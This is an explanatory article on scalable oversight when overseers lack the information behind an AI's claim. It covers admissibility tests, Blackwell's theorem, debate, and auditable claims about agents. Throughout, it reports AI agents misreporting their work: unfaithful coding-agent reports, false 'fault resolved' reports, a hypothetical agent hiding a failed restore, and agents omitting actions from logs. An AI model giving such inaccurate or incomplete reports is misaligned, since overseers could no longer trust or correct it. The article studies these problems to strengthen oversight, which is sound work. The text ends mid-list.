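# Scalable oversight when the overseer lacks the information an AI's claim depends on

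## The problem: judging a claim without the facts behind it

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully evaluate. It arises in training, where someone's verdict on an answer becomes a reward that shapes the model, and in use, where someone has to decide whether to act on a model's report. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives an early example, an office-cleaning robot. Its designers would like to reward it according to how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the designers use a quicker signal, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The robot can then earn a high reward by hiding the mess under the rug.

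The supervisor in that story lacks time, but later definitions emphasize ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes techniques by which less capable systems might oversee more capable ones. Neither definition mentions what the supervisor can see. Yet Bowman and colleagues also write of models with "important knowledge or capabilities that we lack". Lacking knowledge is a separate problem from lacking capability, because even a very capable supervisor with plenty of time cannot check a claim about something they are not allowed to examine.

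Most of what researchers know about the problem comes from theory and experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Overseers, claims and observation channels

The overseer is the person or AI system that decides whether to accept an AI's claim or reward its work. Researchers usually call the overseer a judge when it decides after reading arguments. A claim is a statement, such as "all the tests passed", that is true in some possible states of the world and false in others. The overseer seldom observes the state of the world directly. Instead, it has an observation channel, which is everything that carries evidence about the world to it, such as a log, a sensor, or a set of quotations from a document.

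The information missing from a system's inputs matters more than how confident anyone is. *Knowledization* (Jiao, Ho et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that estimates distance from several sensors. If an engineer removes the range sensor, two scenes that differ only in distance may produce exactly the same readings, and no later processing can tell them apart. Noise is a lesser problem because it makes the scenes harder to distinguish from a few readings but doesn't erase the difference. A stored map might still give the right distance without the range sensor, but the support for that estimate would come entirely from the map. *Knowledization* notes that the model can remain confident in all of these cases.

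An engineer asks an agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) to back up a company's database overnight. In the morning, the agent reports that the backup is complete and restorable. The engineer, who is the overseer here, can see only a log entry showing that a file with the expected name exists. The entry would be the same if the file were empty or broke off halfway through, so it doesn't establish that the backup is complete or restorable.

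*Backups Verified by Restore* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a backup that was reported as "OK" for twelve days even though its archive was empty. The archive was empty because no program was writing to the underlying storage volume. Mikhalev counts a backup as verified only after somebody has restored from it.

### Who has the missing fact

The engineer sees the same screen whatever the agent knows. Any of three situations could produce that screen, and they call for different remedies.

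In one, the agent ran a trial restore during the night, saw it fail, and left this out of its report, so the AI has a fact that the overseer lacks. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments built around this situation. Judges answered questions about a science-fiction story they could not read, relying on people who had read it and might be arguing for the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues call such people unreliable experts because they have access to the truth but may not report it accurately.

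In another case, nobody has tried a restore, and the file now sits on a storage system that neither the agent nor the engineer can reach. Neither of them knows whether a restore would work, and the most an honest agent can do is say so. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) works through a constructed case of this kind. A firm's policy requires a person to approve certain outgoing emails before its agent sends them. For one email, the agent's log names no approval, and the server log that should have recorded one was lost in a storage migration. The paper's verdict on that email is "undecidable", and better questioning of the agent would not recover the missing record.

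In the remaining case, the AI lacks a fact that the overseer could obtain, as when the engineer has permission to start a test server and the agent does not. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real session that comes close to this. A user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and met the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only after the user objected, and found that the routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. The flaw was in code the agent could have checked, so it lacked the fact only because it had not looked.

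Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports that AI agents wrote in real sessions and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support.

*Incident-Arena* (2026) provides a cleaner example by modifying a task in which an agent must repair a database. An added process, which the agent could not reach, restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent still reported the fault resolved. In each of those runs, it had checked only once, with a test write that happened to succeed before the fault returned, so it was not concealing a fault it had seen persist. External checks of the system's actual state caught all 11 false reports. In the other 6 runs, the agent reported the fault unresolved, so a correct report was possible even with the agent's limited view.

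Dishonesty is only part of the problem. An agent that conceals a failed restore needs a reason to disclose it. If nobody can access the file, even a perfectly honest agent leaves the engineer just as uncertain about the backup, and the only remedy is evidence that someone should have arranged to collect earlier. If the engineer can run the restore, running it is much more informative than asking the agent whether it is sure.

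### Lacking information and lacking ability

An information gap is a difference in what two parties can see, while a capability gap is a difference in how well they reason from the same information. The science-fiction experiment has an information gap because the debaters have the story and the judge has only a few quotations. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the board game Go as an example of a capability gap. A novice can see every stone but has no way to judge a move proposed by a superhuman program. The novice can, however, have two copies of the program play on from that move to the end of the game, then count the score.

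One way to tell the gaps apart is to imagine giving the overseer everything the AI can see. If the overseer can then judge the claim, the gap was in information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) in effect ran this test with AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. On reading tasks where the protocols hid an article from the judge, judges were more accurate when given the article than with any form of assisted judging, even for the weakest model. On the mathematics and logic tasks, the judge already had the whole question and might still get it wrong.

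Experimenters have often used an information gap as a stand-in for a capability gap, because hiding a text is much easier than recruiting a debater who reasons better than any human. Kenton and colleagues object that this limits what the experiments can show, and their results support the objection. When an article was hidden from the judges, all but the weakest did better with debate than answering alone, but when nothing was hidden, judges weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate. A method's success with an information gap is therefore weak evidence about how it will handle a capability gap.

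*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tests debate without hidden texts, using a strong model as debater and laypeople or weaker models as judges. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker models saw no comparable gain in most settings. Carro and colleagues describe this set-up as a capability asymmetry, but that seems only partly right, because the debater may also know facts that the judge doesn't. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s constrained an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. A layperson who gets that wrong may reason well but never have come across the fact, which the debater probably picked up in training.

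Time limits also make it harder to distinguish lacking information from being unable to use it. Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The full text was available, but the time limit had much the same effect as withholding most of it. (With help from an unreliable chat assistant, participants still beat their unaided scores by up to 36 percentage points.) Conversely, an engineer who receives a million lines of raw log may have all the necessary information and still fail to find the line that matters.

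### Accessible and inaccessible information

Some facts are harder to obtain than the contents of a hidden article. Paul Christiano, who works on aligning AI systems with human intentions, classifies facts by whether training can teach a model to report them. He calls a fact accessible if people can check it directly, using other accessible facts where necessary, or if a model comes to report it as a by-product of learning facts that people can check. For instance, a model that learns to predict the next day might also be able to predict the next month, though Christiano regards this kind of transfer as uncertain. He calls all other facts inaccessible. *Introduction to inaccessible information* defines the term more loosely, as anything a model knows that an outsider cannot reliably learn.

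Christiano explains the idea mostly through contrasting pairs. What a financial statement says is accessible, but how much money someone really has may not be. Other pairs are what Alice will say and what she is thinking, what a computer screen shows and whether an intruder controls the computer, and whether an argument is convincing and whether it is correct. In each pair, the first fact is checkable and is a symptom of the second, which is usually what people care about.

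A model may well need to represent an underlying fact to predict its observable effects. For example, representing Alice's thoughts helps it predict what she will say. But nothing in the training requires the model to state what it represents. Researchers use the term "latent knowledge" for information that a model uses internally but doesn't state in its answers. Rewarding the model for plausible statements about Alice's thoughts is risky because it may learn to give whichever answer its trainers find most believable.

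By this standard the state of the backup is accessible, because somebody can restore the file and look. Christiano requires only that people could run such a check even once during training. Restoring the file would not reveal whether the agent internally represented the backup as sound when it reported success, so that is a much better candidate for inaccessible information.

### Debate, consultancy and decomposition

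Three procedures come up repeatedly in attempts to help an overseer across these gaps.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems each answer a question and take turns making short statements before a judge picks the winner. They hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", so that a system trained to win learns to tell the truth. When material is too large for the judge to read, the debaters may reveal small parts of it, but the evidence must be genuine and revealed at some point. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin is never revealed.

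In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may question it before deciding. In Michael and colleagues' version, the AI argues for the wrong answer half the time. They designed it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Consultancy serves mainly as a baseline that debate should outperform.

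Decomposition means splitting a question into smaller ones, each answerable with only part of the context. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of someone who must name the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. That person may be able to divide up the question without reading the whole document and pass the pieces to AI assistants, repeating this until each piece depends on a few isolated facts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that for some research questions a few pieces will remain judgement calls on which human experts disagree, but that splitting is still worthwhile if each piece is easier to judge correctly than the original question.

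## Testing whether the available information could settle the claim

Before deciding whether an AI's claim is true, an overseer can check whether its observation channel could ever settle the claim. Jiao and colleagues propose a test that starts with a list of possible states of the world and, for each state, the probability of every observation the overseer might receive. The test groups together states that give every observation exactly the same probability, because no observation can help the overseer tell them apart. A claim is admissible if its truth value is the same throughout each group, though it may differ between groups.

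The test compares whole distributions of observations, so two states can share some observations and still fall into different groups. For example, a fair die and a loaded die can both show a six, but with different probabilities.

### A backup with three possible states

The engineer's agent reports that the backup is finished. Suppose the overnight job could have written no file, an intact file or a corrupt file. The log lists a file if one exists and otherwise lists nothing. A restore test would show only success or failure.

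| State | Log | Restore test | "A file exists" | "The data can be restored" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No file | nothing listed | failure | false | false |
| Intact file | file listed | success | true | true |
| Corrupt file | file listed | failure | true | false |

An overseer who sees only the log can tell whether a file exists, but not whether it is intact or corrupt. The claim "A file exists" therefore passes the test. "The data can be restored" fails because it is true of an intact file and false of a corrupt one, and the log is the same for both.

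Adding the restore test fixes this, because each of the three states then produces a different pair of readings. Every group now contains a single state, so every claim about these three states passes. Without the log, the restore test could settle whether the data can be restored but not whether a file exists, because it fails both when the file is corrupt and when there is no file.

A claim can fail this test even though some observations would settle it. For example, if the log lists nothing, the engineer knows that the data cannot be restored. *Value-Refined Modal Fixed-Point Semantics with Certified Choice and Public Share-Alike Certificates* (2026) defines an observer as knowing a claim in a given state if the claim is true in every state with the same observation. Admissibility is more demanding because the channel has to settle the claim whichever state occurs, so it suits an engineer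 who is choosing what to record before the job runs. An engineer who already has the log can use the paper's definition.

### The factorisation theorem

The main theorem in *Knowledization* expresses admissibility as a property of functions. Let q be the function that takes each state x to its group, and let c be the claim, treated as a function from states to truth values. The claim is admissible exactly when there is a function c̃, defined on groups, such that

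c(x) = c̃(q(x)) for every state x.

Someone who knew only which group a state belongs to could then work out whether the claim is true in that state. If c has one value throughout each group, let c̃ assign that value to the group. Conversely, if c̃ exists, two states in the same group give it the same input, so c must have the same value in both. For "the data can be restored", c̃ would have to assign both true and false to the group containing the intact and corrupt files, which no function can do.

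Jiao and colleagues present this as a standard fact about grouping and claim no new mathematics. Statisticians already use the same condition. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) calls a quantity "identified" if it takes the same value for any two parameters that give the data the same distribution. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) traces the idea to work by Koopmans and Reiersøl in 1950, and adds that no amount of sampling under the same protocol can separate equivalent cases. The engineer could collect a thousand more nights of the same log without learning whether any of the files were intact.

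### Why further processing cannot restore a missing distinction

The engineer might give the log to a more capable AI and ask for its opinion. If the AI has no other information, its answer depends on the state of the world only through the log. Write P(z | x) for the probability of log z in state x, and E(y | z) for the probability that the AI gives answer y after reading z. The probability of answer y in state x is the sum of E(y | z) × P(z | x) over all logs z. If two states give every log the same probability, they also give every answer the same probability, so the engineer cannot use the answer to tell them apart.

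This argument requires E to be the same in every state. An agent that ran a trial restore and let the result affect its answer would break that condition. Its answer would be a new observation channel, and could distinguish the intact file from the corrupt one if the agent answered differently in the two cases. If the agent reports success in both cases, its answer adds no information.

The statistician David Blackwell studied the broader question of when one source of evidence is better than another. He called a source an experiment, a set of probability distributions over observations, one for each possible state of the world. One experiment is a garbling of another if someone could reproduce it by altering the other's observations, perhaps at random, without learning anything more about the state.

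QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an example with two states. The original experiment has three signals, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one state and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the other. Garbling it replaces each middle signal with one of the two outer signals, chosen by a coin toss. The outer signals then have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 in one state and 0.25 and 0.75 in the other. No procedure can recover the original experiment from the garbled one. An observer who starts with even odds can reach about 86% confidence with the original but never more than 75% with the garbled version, and further processing of the garbled signal can only move beliefs back towards even odds.

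By Blackwell's theorem, one experiment is a garbling of another exactly when every decision maker, whatever their prior beliefs and possible losses, does at least as well with the other. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) proved that the ungarbled experiment is always at least as good, but proved the converse only for two states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a proof that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

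Under Blackwell's theorem, a decision-maker with the full information does at least as well as one with a garbling of it, and for some decisions the two do equally well. An engineer who only needs to know whether a file exists loses nothing by having the log without the restore test, although the log is a garbling of the two together. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, therefore overstates the theorem in writing that an AI whose model of the world is a garbling of reality will make suboptimal decisions for any objective.

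If one channel is a garbling of another, every claim that is admissible under the garbled channel is also admissible under the original. But admissibility leaves out much of what Blackwell's ordering captures. Both of QuantEcon's experiments give the two states different distributions, so the same claims are admissible under both, even though the original experiment is clearly more useful. Some channels cannot be ranked, such as the log and the restore test. Neither is a garbling of the other, because each distinguishes two states that the other does not.

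*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) applies the ordering to AI safety. It defines an assistant's action as interfering with observation if the action leaves the human with a less informative signal, in Blackwell's sense, than another available action would. A backup agent that switched off error messages would fit this definition if the engineer could reconstruct the shorter log from the full one but not the reverse.

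Processing can still help an overseer who has the necessary information but cannot use it. Suppose a log contains a very long number, and the claim concerns that number's smallest prime factor. The number determines the factor, so the claim is admissible, but the engineer may have no practical way to find it. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains the standard theorem that processing data cannot increase the information they carry about something else. But Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to what an observer can compute, and on their measure computation can create it. The admissibility test detects only information gaps, so a claim can pass and still be beyond an overseer with a capability gap.

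### Probable claims that fail, and weak evidence that passes

A claim that fails this test may still be very likely to be true. Suppose that, over many nights, 97% of backup jobs produced an intact file, 2% a corrupt file and 1% no file. If this morning's log lists a file, that rules out the no-file case and raises the probability that the data can be restored from 97% to 97/99, or about 98%.

But reading the log leaves the odds of an intact file against a corrupt one unchanged at 97 to 2, so the engineer's confidence that the file is intact comes entirely from past experience. If somebody replaced the storage system last week and the new one corrupts half of all files, the log will look the same and the engineer, unaware of the change, will still be 98% confident.

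*Statistical learning does not always entail knowledge* (2025) concludes that if the data cover too few of the features relevant to a proposition, full learning is sometimes impossible and full knowledge is always impossible.

A claim can pass this test on very little information. For example, a checker might read one randomly chosen block of a million-block file and report whether it is damaged. If a corrupt file has exactly one bad block, it gets a clean report with probability 0.999999, while an intact file always gets one. Those distributions differ, so adding this checker to the log makes "the data can be restored" admissible, but one clean report is almost no evidence that the file is intact. The engineer would need about three million independent checks to have a 95% chance of finding the bad block, and would do better to read every block once.

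The test is therefore most useful for identifying evidence that will leave the claim unsettled in some cases, however much more of it the overseer collects. Evidence that passes distinguishes the relevant states to some degree, but that may be far too little to act on.

### When a shortcut gives the right answer

Comparing every pair of states is impractical when the state is a set of continuous quantities. For one important class of channels, a matrix calculation gives the exact answer. Suppose the observation is

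Z = HX + ε,

where X is a vector of unknown quantities, H is a matrix describing what the sensors measure, and ε is Gaussian noise that affects every measurement to some extent. The claim reports some linear combination of the unknowns, CX. (A claim here can have a numerical value as well as a truth value.) Two states produce the same distribution exactly when HX is the same for both. The claim is therefore admissible if and only if every change to X that leaves HX unchanged also leaves CX unchanged. In matrix terms, the null space of H must lie inside the null space of C.

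For example, a dashboard might show the combined size of two files, with some measurement error. Making one file a gigabyte larger and the other a gigabyte smaller leaves the total unchanged, so a claim about the total passes the test but a claim about either file alone does not. *Nonlinear fiscal multiplier controlling for policy and economic regimes* (2026) applies the same rule to an economic model, where the data can identify the sum of a constant and a term specific to one economic regime even when they cannot identify the two separately.

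The null-space rule doesn't depend on the amount of noise, but it assumes that the unknown quantities can vary freely, at least within some region. If one file were always twice the size of the other, both sizes could be calculated from the total, even though the rule would reject a claim about either one. In such cases, comparing pairs of states is still the correct test.

### Squares, cubes and misleading local tests

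A common shortcut for more complicated channels is to examine small changes around one state. Fisher information measures how sharply the distribution of observations responds to such changes. If it is zero in some direction, a local test treats movement in that direction as undetectable. Jiao and colleagues give two simple cases where this reasoning is misleading. Both involve a single unknown number x, which may be positive or negative.

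In one example, a sensor reports x² plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. Near x = 3, a small change in x shifts the average reading noticeably, and the Fisher information, 4x², is 36, so a local test shows no problem. But x = −3 produces the same distribution as x = 3, so no number of readings can reveal the sign of x. A claim about the distance of x from zero remains admissible.

In the other case, the sensor reports x³ plus the same noise. No two real numbers have the same cube, so every value of x produces a different distribution, and every claim about x is admissible. A local test at x = 0 wrongly suggests that the sensor cannot detect changes in x, because the Fisher information, 9x⁴, is zero there.

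The local test compares only neighbouring states, so it cannot detect that 3 and −3 are indistinguishable. It gives a wrong result at zero for a different reason. It measures only the initial rate of change, which is zero for the cube at that point even though the cube's value changes as the state moves away from zero. Jiao and colleagues prove that an admissible claim must pass the local test if the directions with zero Fisher information are exactly those in which the state can move without leaving its group of indistinguishable states. The cube violates this condition at zero. Except in special cases such as the linear one, passing the local test is never enough by itself to show that a claim is admissible.

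They tested the practical consequence on two claims about states that a sensor could not distinguish. Their system certified neither claim when it used the full comparison, but wrongly certified both without it. In the linear-Gaussian setting, where the shortcut is exact, using it saved 200,000 full comparisons and produced no disagreements.

### Certified, rejected and unresolved

*Knowledization* makes the admissibility test part of a larger procedure with three verdicts. The procedure rejects a claim if it can prove the claim inadmissible. It certifies a claim if it can prove the claim admissible, the observations support the claim strongly enough, and any required checks on the source of that support succeed. It leaves every other claim unresolved. The system then "promotes" certified claims, meaning it releases them as established. Unresolved claims include those for which nobody has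 found a reliable way to run the admissibility test, such as claims about the cubed quantity when only the local test is available.

"Rejected" means that the observation channel cannot settle the claim. The backup may still be sound, which an engineer in a hurry could miss.

Support is separate from admissibility. To calculate it, Jiao and colleagues divide the probability of the actual observation if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false, then take the logarithm. In their experiments, this score had to exceed 1, which with natural logarithms means the observation is more than 2.7 times as likely if the claim is true. By this standard, the random-block checker would need about a million clean reports to support an intact file over a corrupt one.

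A claim can have strong support and still be inadmissible. "The data can be restored" is false both when the file is corrupt and when there is no file, so the support score depends on how common each kind of failure is assumed to be. Suppose that nine failures out of ten leave no file at all. The log is then certain to list a file if the claim is true and has a 10% chance of listing one if it is false, which gives a support score of 2.3. That is well above the threshold, but the log still cannot distinguish an intact file from a corrupt one. The score therefore does not help an engineer who is mainly concerned about corrupt files.

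Jiao and colleagues built a set of 7,500 simulated cases to include inadmissible claims that pass the support threshold. All 7,500 claims were inadmissible, and 1,331 (17.7%) passed. The percentage depends on how they built the set, so it does not estimate how often the problem arises elsewhere. In a more general simulated population of 6,000 records, they found the reverse problem 1,854 times, where the model was highly confident in a claim that the observations did not sufficiently support.

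The procedure also records where support comes from, counting direct observations separately from auxiliary information such as a stored map, a retrieved document or the backup system's past success rate. In one experiment, the researchers changed only the auxiliary information. When it favoured the claim, the system's combined belief rose by 0.536 on average, while its record of observational support stayed the same. The researchers had designed the two records to be independent, so the unchanged score mainly confirms that the software worked as intended. The large rise in belief is a better argument for keeping the records separate, because an overseer who saw only a single confidence score could not tell that the sensors had contributed nothing to the increase.

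### What the controlled experiments found

The main simulations used a linear sensor model and 12 claim templates. Jiao and colleagues removed observation channels in stages, so that the sensors could distinguish changes in three independent directions, then two, then one. The number of admissible templates fell from 12 to 6 to 3. When the researchers restored the channels, all 12 templates became admissible again. Varying the noise by a factor of 16 did not change the number of admissible templates.

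These results follow from the theory, and the simulation confirms that the implementation is consistent with it. They also show that losing a sensor need not lower confidence in every claim equally. Claims that depended on the missing direction became inadmissible, while others were unaffected.

A further simulation compared the procedure with a method that ranked claims by how certain a probabilistic model was about them. Each of 20 datasets contained 2,400 claims, and both methods had to promote exactly 480 of them, so neither could look safer just by accepting fewer claims. About 25% of the claims promoted by the certainty-based method were inadmissible, compared with none for the procedure, which included an admissibility test.

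Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that zero was the expected result, because their method could promote only claims that had passed the structural test. The 0.250 figure is more informative because it shows how many inadmissible claims a certainty ranking can let through. But it depends on the mix of claims in the simulation, and we can infer little from it about the rate in other settings, such as coding agents' reports.

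Other parts of the procedure performed less well. When several sources carried overlapping evidence, the procedure misidentified the source of support for 35.7% of promoted claims, compared with 65.4% for a simple rule that credited the strongest source. In a test of the support threshold, the estimator passed every record, so removing the threshold made no difference. About 55% of promoted claims in that test lacked the required support.

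### What happened outside the controlled setting

The admissibility test requires a claim with a definite meaning, which turned out to be difficult to produce. Grounding is the step that connects the words of a claim to the particular things they refer to, such as "the backup" to a specific file. Jiao and colleagues tested this in simulated scenes with six objects each and only five kinds of claim. Their system generated candidates for 151,865 of 177,760 target claims, kept 108,700 of those after limiting each scene to 32 candidates, and connected 30,749 to exactly the right objects. Only 17.3% of the claims it proposed were grounded exactly. If a claim is connected to the wrong file, even a correct verdict on it is of little use, and no later step in the procedure can fix the mistake.

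The difficulties grew in more realistic simulations of 40 houses, where the system had to identify objects from rendered images and other sensor data. Exact grounding fell to 0.099. The support estimator rejected every candidate, so the system certified nothing.

Two studies with data from real vehicles were no more encouraging. One examined whether street maps still matched what a vehicle's sensors detected. The researchers split a neural network's score into a part from the sensors and a part from the map, and accepted a claim that the map matched only if both parts supported it. Only 81 of 4,459 records met this condition. The researchers also used conflict between the two parts to identify wrong maps, but this method's balanced accuracy was about 0.482, slightly worse than guessing.

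The other study concerned claims about the type and position of nearby objects. The rule accepted a claim only if a complete set of readings from a laser range sensor was available at that moment. Of the claims it accepted, 98.2% were wrong, compared with 97.1% when the researchers selected the same share of claims by confidence alone. Both figures are high because the study included many weak detections that a working system would normally discard. Availability was the same for every claim made at a given moment, so the rule could not account for whether the laser had hit the object in question.

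Neither vehicle study tested the admissibility criterion directly, because nobody knew which states of a real street would produce the same distribution of sensor readings. The studies tested substitutes for other parts of the procedure, and those substitutes failed, so Jiao and colleagues do not claim that their method works in real use.

### Who supplies the list of possible states?

The verdict on a claim depends on which states are on the list. "A file exists" passes with the three backup states. But if the logging program can write its entry before the file reaches the disk and then crash, the list needs a fourth state, in which there is no file. That state falls into the same group as the intact and corrupt files, so the claim now fails. The restore test can also miss a state. An archive like the one Mikhalev described, which existed but was empty, might restore without an error and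 return nothing, in which case the test would also have to check the contents.

A claim that fails the test will still fail if more states are added to the list, because the pair of states that made it fail is still there. A claim that passes may fail once missing states are added, so an incomplete list can pass claims that should fail. This is dangerous if the AI under supervision writes the list, because it could get a claim passed by omitting a state that would make it fail. But a list that includes every conceivable forgery of every record would make almost no claim admissible. Somebody has to judge which possibilities are worth including, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to do so.

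An experienced engineer could probably write a reasonable list for a backup. It is much harder to see how anyone could write one for "this software is secure" or "this research plan is sound". Jiao and colleagues worked with finite sets of claims and say they have not solved how to generate or ground unrestricted ones. Their theorem covers any claim whose meaning and possible states someone has already specified, but specifying these for an open-ended claim may take most of the effort.

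Showing that the available information cannot settle a claim is much easier than showing that it can. It takes only two realistic states that would produce the same observations, one in which the claim is true and one in which it is false, and finding them doesn't require a complete list of possible states. A human reviewer or another AI could search for such a pair, and each pair found would also indicate what evidence to collect next. In the backup example, the pair is an intact file and a corrupt one with the same log entry, so the reviewer needs evidence that would differ between the two files.

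## Naming in advance the records that would settle a claim about an AI agent

The admissibility test is fairly easy to apply to a claim about a backup because the claim has a clear meaning. Many claims about AI agents are much vaguer. A firm may say that "a person approves every external email" without explaining which emails count as external, what counts as approval, or where someone could check.

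Zhao proposes that whoever makes a claim about an AI agent should specify four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes each one, and the rule for turning those records into a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. Zhao calls a claim that meets these conditions "auditable". An auditable claim may still be false, and the audit may fail to settle it.

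Much of this practice comes from professional auditing, where an accountant, before accepting the work, asks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable. Setting the criteria in advance also stops a firm from choosing whichever definition of approval its surviving records satisfy. In the backup example, the engineer might require every nightly backup in March to restore on a separate server and match the original files. The record would be that server's log, which the agent cannot edit, and one failed restore would contradict the claim.

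### Six common claims

Zhao works out what evidence six common claims would need. For the claim about approvals, the evidence is a grant, a permission that a separate authorisation server issues and logs.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Identifiers in the run records match the model, tools and controls in force | Whether the model's documentation covers those controls |
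| Every external action is logged | The log matches, in both directions, an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
| A person approves every external transmission | A valid, user-approved grant covers each action and its details, such as the recipient | What the approver understood, and who is legally responsible |
| The agent follows policy P | The policy version in force, checked against the action and approval records | Compliance with rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
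| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures match a checkpoint that another party holds, and a record the agent does not write confirms completeness | Whether anyone could tamper with the log, and any events without a second record |
| Our evaluation shows the agent catches excessive privileges | A repeatable test of a named version, compared with a trivial baseline on each data source | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

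Only the last row comes with measurements. Zhao used a benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations to score a rule for spotting agents with more privileges than their tasks need. The rule's overall F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, was 0.654, compared with 0.601 for flagging every agent. Its score ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across the six data sources, and on two of them it was slightly worse than flagging every agent.

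### One claim and five states of the evidence

Zhao's worked case replaces the firm's statement about approvals with the narrower claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, a signed-in person must approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment before the email goes out. Three systems write the relevant records. The agent logs its actions, the authorisation server logs grants, and a mail gateway logs every external delivery.

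The records contradict the claim if they establish one violation. They support it only if they show that the auditor has a record of every relevant email and that every email complied. Otherwise the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor must name the missing record.

At first, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step but lets the agent email any address. The configuration contains no record of what the agent sent, so the auditor cannot tell from it whether the March claim is true.

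The auditor then obtains all three logs for one email. The server logged a person's approval four seconds before the gateway logged the delivery, and the recipient and attachment match. That email complied, but the auditor would have to check every other March delivery the same way before supporting the whole claim.

In the third state, a user clicked in the agent's chat window to confirm an email to a press address, but the server's log contains no grant for it. If that log is complete, this one email is enough to make the March claim false. The user may well have meant to send it, but P-7 requires a grant, and the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation.

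In the fourth state, the server's log for the relevant hour was lost in the storage migration. Reporting a violation would be a mistake because the grant may have existed. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

In the final case, the agent's signed log passes every integrity check but lists three emails, while the gateway's record lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The overseer can't tell whether that email broke the policy until another record identifies the sender.

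Another proof by Zhao shows why supporting a claim is harder than contradicting it. If the auditor has only the agent's log, that log would look the same if the agent had sent an unapproved email and left it out. A rule that never gives a wrong verdict therefore cannot return "supported", as with an inadmissible claim. Signing the log doesn't help because the signature covers only the entries in the log.

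The proofs assume that independent systems record events accurately and that the agent may omit actions from its log but never invents them. If agents could also invent entries, support would be no easier to obtain, and a contradiction that relied on the agent's log alone would be less reliable. The emails in the case are fictional, and Zhao did not test the method on a real or simulated agent.

### From a log entry to a finding

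Records can be complete and accurate but still not bear on the claim. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) describes two agents at one company. One is allowed to read confidential files about a deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. The log shows a permitted read and a permitted message. It would look the same whether or not the message used information from the files, so it can't settle whether the barrier between the deal and the traders held.

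Janssen proposes an "evidentiary-adequacy criterion" for yes-or-no findings about whether an event in some legal category was related to another event in a particular way. The record must contain both a "typing", which assigns events to the legal category, and the relation itself, such as where information came from or whether someone's authority was still valid. In the example, the record would have to mark the files as confidential and the trading desk as a restricted recipient, and link the message to its sources.

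The claim that the barrier held would fail the admissibility test too, but Janssen's criterion is more specific about what an ordinary log is likely to lack, so an engineer can use it to decide what to add before the agents start work. However, requiring both a typing and a relation for every finding seems too strict, since one finding in Janssen's own experiment plan depends on typing alone.

A record can meet the criterion and still be false or incomplete. Someone could read a confidential file on one screen and enter its contents by hand on another, leaving no link for the software to record. Janssen plans to give expert panels either a plain log, a log with information about sources, or a record with both typing and relations. If the panel with the plain log does as well as the panel with the full record on questions about relations, the criterion is wrong or trivial. Janssen's report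 contains no results from this experiment.

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tested some cruder ways of judging evidence on 64 synthetic cases, most with some of the evidence deliberately removed or made to conflict. A rule that accepted the evidence whenever any trace of a decision existed wrongly accepted it in 75% of cases. Looking for a ledger entry instead reduced this to 50%. These percentages depend on how many damaged records Solozobov included, so they don't estimate how often companies wrongly accept evidence. A more careful method, which checked each required fact separately, never accepted inadequate evidence, but its average accuracy in classifying those facts was only 56.25%.

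### Claims about a model's stated reasoning

Overseers sometimes monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before giving an answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that researchers often use evidence for one property of this reasoning to support a claim about another. They separate four properties:

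- **Visibility:** an observer can see some form of the reasoning.
- **Mechanistic faithfulness:** the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer.
- **Behavioural monitorability:** a particular monitor can detect a particular behaviour better than a baseline.
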